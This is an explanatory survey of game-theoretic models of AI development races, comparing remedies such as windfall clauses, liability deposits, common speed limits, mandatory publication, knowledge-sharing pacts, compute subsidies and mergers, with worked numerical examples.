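Here w measures how much worse a competitor finds the donation than keeping the money. At w = 0 it finds them equally good, and at w = 1 it finds the donation as bad as a disaster. The table applies the formula to two teams that know each other's capabilities, with e = 0.5, m = 2 and w = 0.3.

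| Share of the prize pledged | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster | Each team's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| Half | 0.29 | 14% | 0.62 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 0.70 |

Both teams gain from giving the prize away because they are more likely to survive to enjoy the result, but only if they value the causes enough. If w is 0.6, a full pledge still removes the danger, but each team expects only 0.40 and would refuse to sign. Five teams would sign even at 0.6, because their race without the clause is so dangerous that each expects only 0.33. Bova and colleagues find that firms generally have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous.

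A firm that stays out would benefit from the others' caution without giving anything up, so the clause in the model takes effect only if every competitor signs. Firms also rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. Without the clause, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could reach a safety level of only 0.4. If everyone pledged 68% of the prize, that leader could be fully safe, and its expected payoff would double to about 0.80. Only a leader far enough ahead to be fully safe without the clause would lose by signing.

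The harder problem is getting the winner to pay what it pledged after the race, when it has already won safely and paying makes it no safer. O'Keefe and colleagues recognized that a company with such profits might also have the power to obstruct the courts. If the two teams in the table expected the winner to pay only half of a full pledge, they would take the same risks as if they had pledged half.

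Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner can divide the prize. Profits are easy to divide, but a state that shared its military power equally with a rival would lose its supremacy.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the share that would stop premature deployment by two players who are certain to race. Deployment is premature if it leaves the two players together worse off. The loser must receive at least

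(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

of the prize, where π is the chance that the technology is safe, D is each player's loss in a disaster and I is the cost of deployment. In the earlier example, π was 0.9 and I was 9, and players deployed once the technology was worth more than 10. If D is 90, deployment pays for both players together only above 30, and the loser needs 33% of the prize. If D is 900, deployment pays only above 210, and the loser needs 48%.

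Giving the loser a small share of the prize has little effect, since a 10% share raises the point of deployment only from 10 to 12.5. At 50%, neither player gains by going first, and each would rather let the other pay for deployment. Tan would still err on the side of sharing too much, because the loss from a delay is limited and the loss from a disaster may not be.

### Making the winner liable

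Liability falls only on the player that deploys, so it does not cancel out of the decision as a shared loss does. Tan finds that liability must reach 2D to stop premature deployment. When D is 900, a liability of 1,800 raises the point of deployment from 10 to 210. Partial liability also helps, since a liability of 300 raises it to 43.

A polluter normally takes the harm to itself into account, so making it pay for the harm to others is enough. In this model, a player disregards even its own loss, so the liability has to cover both players' losses.

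No court could collect damages after human extinction, and Tan concedes that no company or state could set aside twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He argues that liability can still deter unsafe deployment beforehand. A developer would deposit money with an independent custodian and forfeit it for deploying without an outside safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. The same hidden flaw could cause a survivable accident or a fatal one, so a penalty that makes developers look for such flaws reduces both dangers.

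The deposit could also be much smaller than 2D, because a developer that deployed without a certificate would be certain to lose it, whereas Tan's formula multiplies the liability by the 10% chance of disaster. In the example, a deposit of 180 would deter uncertified deployment as strongly as a liability of 1,800 after a disaster.

This protection depends on how reliable the certificate is, since the developer of a dangerous system that passed the test would lose nothing. Tan adds that a player that fears losing everything to its rival may be willing to forfeit its deposit to win. In addition, the players in his model are states, and no regulator has authority over both.

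### One laboratory's restraint and a common limit

A speed limit restricts what competitors may do without changing what they want. Gan compares a limit that binds all three laboratories with the same limit adopted by only one. Without a limit, each laboratory spends 50% of its compute on capability research, and the chance of disaster is 75%.

| Limit on research | Rivals' research if only one laboratory adopts the limit | Chance of disaster if one adopts it | Chance of disaster if all do | Part of the common limit's benefit that one achieves |
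|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of compute | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

When one laboratory takes a small step back, its rivals have better odds of winning. That gives them more to lose in a disaster, which is a reason to slow down slightly. But an extra month's head start can also become more valuable to them, which is a reason to speed up. With three laboratories, Gan finds that the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a laboratory's existing business, and speed up if it is worth less. With five laboratories, the threshold is 15 times a laboratory's existing business.

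According to UChicago Harris's description of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm can convince the others that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off.

Gan's inputs suggest that how much a laboratory loses by cutting its research depends on the size of the cut. If it cut from 50% to 10%, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to about 19%, but its expected payoff would barely change because survival would be more likely. If it cut to 0.06%, its chance of winning would be about 1% and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's expected payoff would more than double.

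A common limit avoids this sacrifice because nobody falls behind. The limit also doesn't have to be extreme. In Gan's model, the best limit that delays the technology by no more than a year lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 47%.

Competition law is one obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to slow down can resemble a cartel. Gan suggests treating standards for research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.

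### Why safety requirements are partly offset

A rule could instead require more safety work without limiting speed, as the audits in the White House Accord do. In Gan's model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and the best common limit on speed, it would be 4%.

Requiring laboratories to reserve compute for safety achieves less than it could because they respond by going faster. A racing laboratory in this model keeps speeding up until a month's delay would cut cumulative hazard by 8.3%. Better safety lowers the hazard, so a month's delay prevents less of it and the laboratory goes faster. With 25% of compute reserved for safety, the laboratories put the remaining 75% into research and leave nothing for customers.

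In a separate calculation by Gan, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their old pace. But they respond by raising their research from 50% to 61% of compute, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across several such improvements, Gan finds that faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

Safety requirements are therefore still worth having in this model. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a race between states in which a partial improvement in safety could raise the total danger.

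### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that if all laboratories published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the best common pace even without a limit on their speed. They would then be advancing one shared technology, so no laboratory could get ahead, and moving faster would not improve its chance of winning.

Publication would also remove the risk externality. If three laboratories share every finding, one that slows down delays the common technology by a third as much as it would delay its own. It therefore loses a third as much from the delay and prevents a third as much of the hazard, so it faces the same trade-off as the industry as a whole.

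Gan gives three reasons why real publication would fall short of this.

- A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start. With Gan's inputs, six months' lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6.
- A laboratory can keep some research private, which gives it a reason to speed up again.
- Foreign rivals can read the findings too, and the model leaves them out.

The third problem could make publication harmful, because technical details can help a distant competitor become a close one. Publishing safety findings is less dangerous in this way, but it would not stop laboratories from racing to build more capable systems.

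### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can share some of its knowledge on the condition that the laggard stops competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a pact between two states. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons receive this help in return for promising not to build any.

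In the model, states make discoveries at random, and any discovery might be the decisive one that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one it has already tested, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the pact, both return to racing.

If the leader shares its knowledge in return for the laggard leaving the race, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and only one state is causing accidents. Paying the laggard to leave might not work, because it could take a single payment and then resume the race. If the leader paid in installments, it would stop once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would expect this from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough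 to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

The pact depends on the gap. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being decisive.

| Leader's advantage | Does the leader prefer the pact to a race? | Does the laggard? |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Yes | No |
| Two discoveries | Yes | Yes |
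| Three or more discoveries | No | Yes |

When ordinary discoveries bring smaller benefits, any large enough gap between the leader and the laggard prevents a race, because a distant laggard either accepts the pact or gives up without one. No gap prevents a race when the benefits are very large. Higher stakes can make a pact easier to reach, because a leader with more to lose will keep sharing with a laggard that is further behind.

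The nuclear precedent gives the idea some support. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have. But alliances also help explain the gap, and critics argue that civilian assistance has helped spread weapons technology. The pact also leaves the exclusive prize with the leader, so a laggard that fears domination may refuse the pact.

### Subsidies, input prices and mergers

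A government could try to slow a race by making computing power more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model competitors that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When the competitors are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β

The three symbols describe how strongly one quantity responds to another.

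- α is the percentage rise in the odds of avoiding disaster when a competitor spends 1% more computing power on safety.
- β is the percentage rise in performance when it spends 1% more on performance.
- θ is the percentage fall in the odds of avoiding disaster when performance rises by 1%.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a competitor has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. Computing power then becomes cheaper, and the competitor uses four times as much for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85%. If θ is 1.5, the chance falls to 74%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. A tax on computing power would help only in the second case. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does, so it is hard to know which case applies.

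A large enough subsidy for one competitor can make a disaster very unlikely. The others can no longer keep up, so the favored competitor can spend heavily on safety and still win. Smaller subsidies can increase the danger, even if they go to a more careful competitor, because its rivals may cut their precautions to stay in the race. For many inputs, it is safer to subsidize the competitor that fears disaster less. That competitor then feels less pressure to cut its precautions, while its more careful rival is reluctant to do so anyway.

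Jensen and colleagues checked these patterns by computer for many combinations of inputs but did not prove them. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that performance is useful only for winning. If the favored competitor wanted advanced technology sooner for reasons other than winning, some of the danger would remain.

A very large subsidy has much the same effect as merging the competitors. Having fewer competitors makes the race safer in Gan's model but can make it more dangerous in Polborn's. Only a merger into a single developer makes it safer in both.

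Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can reduce the danger in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, Wioletta Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress. In the same model, adding a public project that puts safety before speed would also help, because it would encourage private competitors to be more careful.

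A merger would concentrate power. A single developer would have no rival to hold down its prices, and control of a very powerful technology could let a company or government escape the courts and voters that normally restrain it. The developer would still ignore harm to outsiders. A merger within one country would also leave foreign rivals in the race, and might give them more reason to fear losing it. Governments can relax a speed limit that proves too strict, but they would find it much harder to break up such a powerful developer.

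### What competitors must be able to verify

Most of these remedies depend on facts that a competitor could hide.

| Remedy | What others need to check |
|---|---|
| Windfall clause | How much the winner earned and whether it paid |
| Deposit against unsafe deployment | Whether an independent tester approved the system |
| Common limit on speed | How much computing power each competitor uses for research |
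| Immediate publication | Whether anyone is holding findings back |
| Knowledge-sharing pact | Whether the laggard has stopped and the leader is sharing |

Cheating on a common limit can give a laboratory a large advantage. With Gan's inputs, a laboratory that secretly finished a year ahead of two equal rivals would raise its chance of winning from 33% to 55%. The Cold War agreements had the same problem, since the ban on biological weapons was much harder to check than the test ban.

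In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager find that a knowledge-sharing pact can survive even when neither side can fully verify what the other is doing. They argue that a leader can tolerate a little secret research by the laggard, and that a large secret program would probably require hiring and purchases that the leader could see.

Tan suggests monitoring computing hardware and requiring independent safety audits. If a player can confirm that its rival is years from being able to deploy, it no longer has to deploy first to avoid losing. In the example with D at 900, the player could wait to deploy until the technology was worth 110 instead of 10.

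Near the end of a race, the same information could be dangerous, because a laggard that sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize, so that the laggard still has something to gain by waiting.
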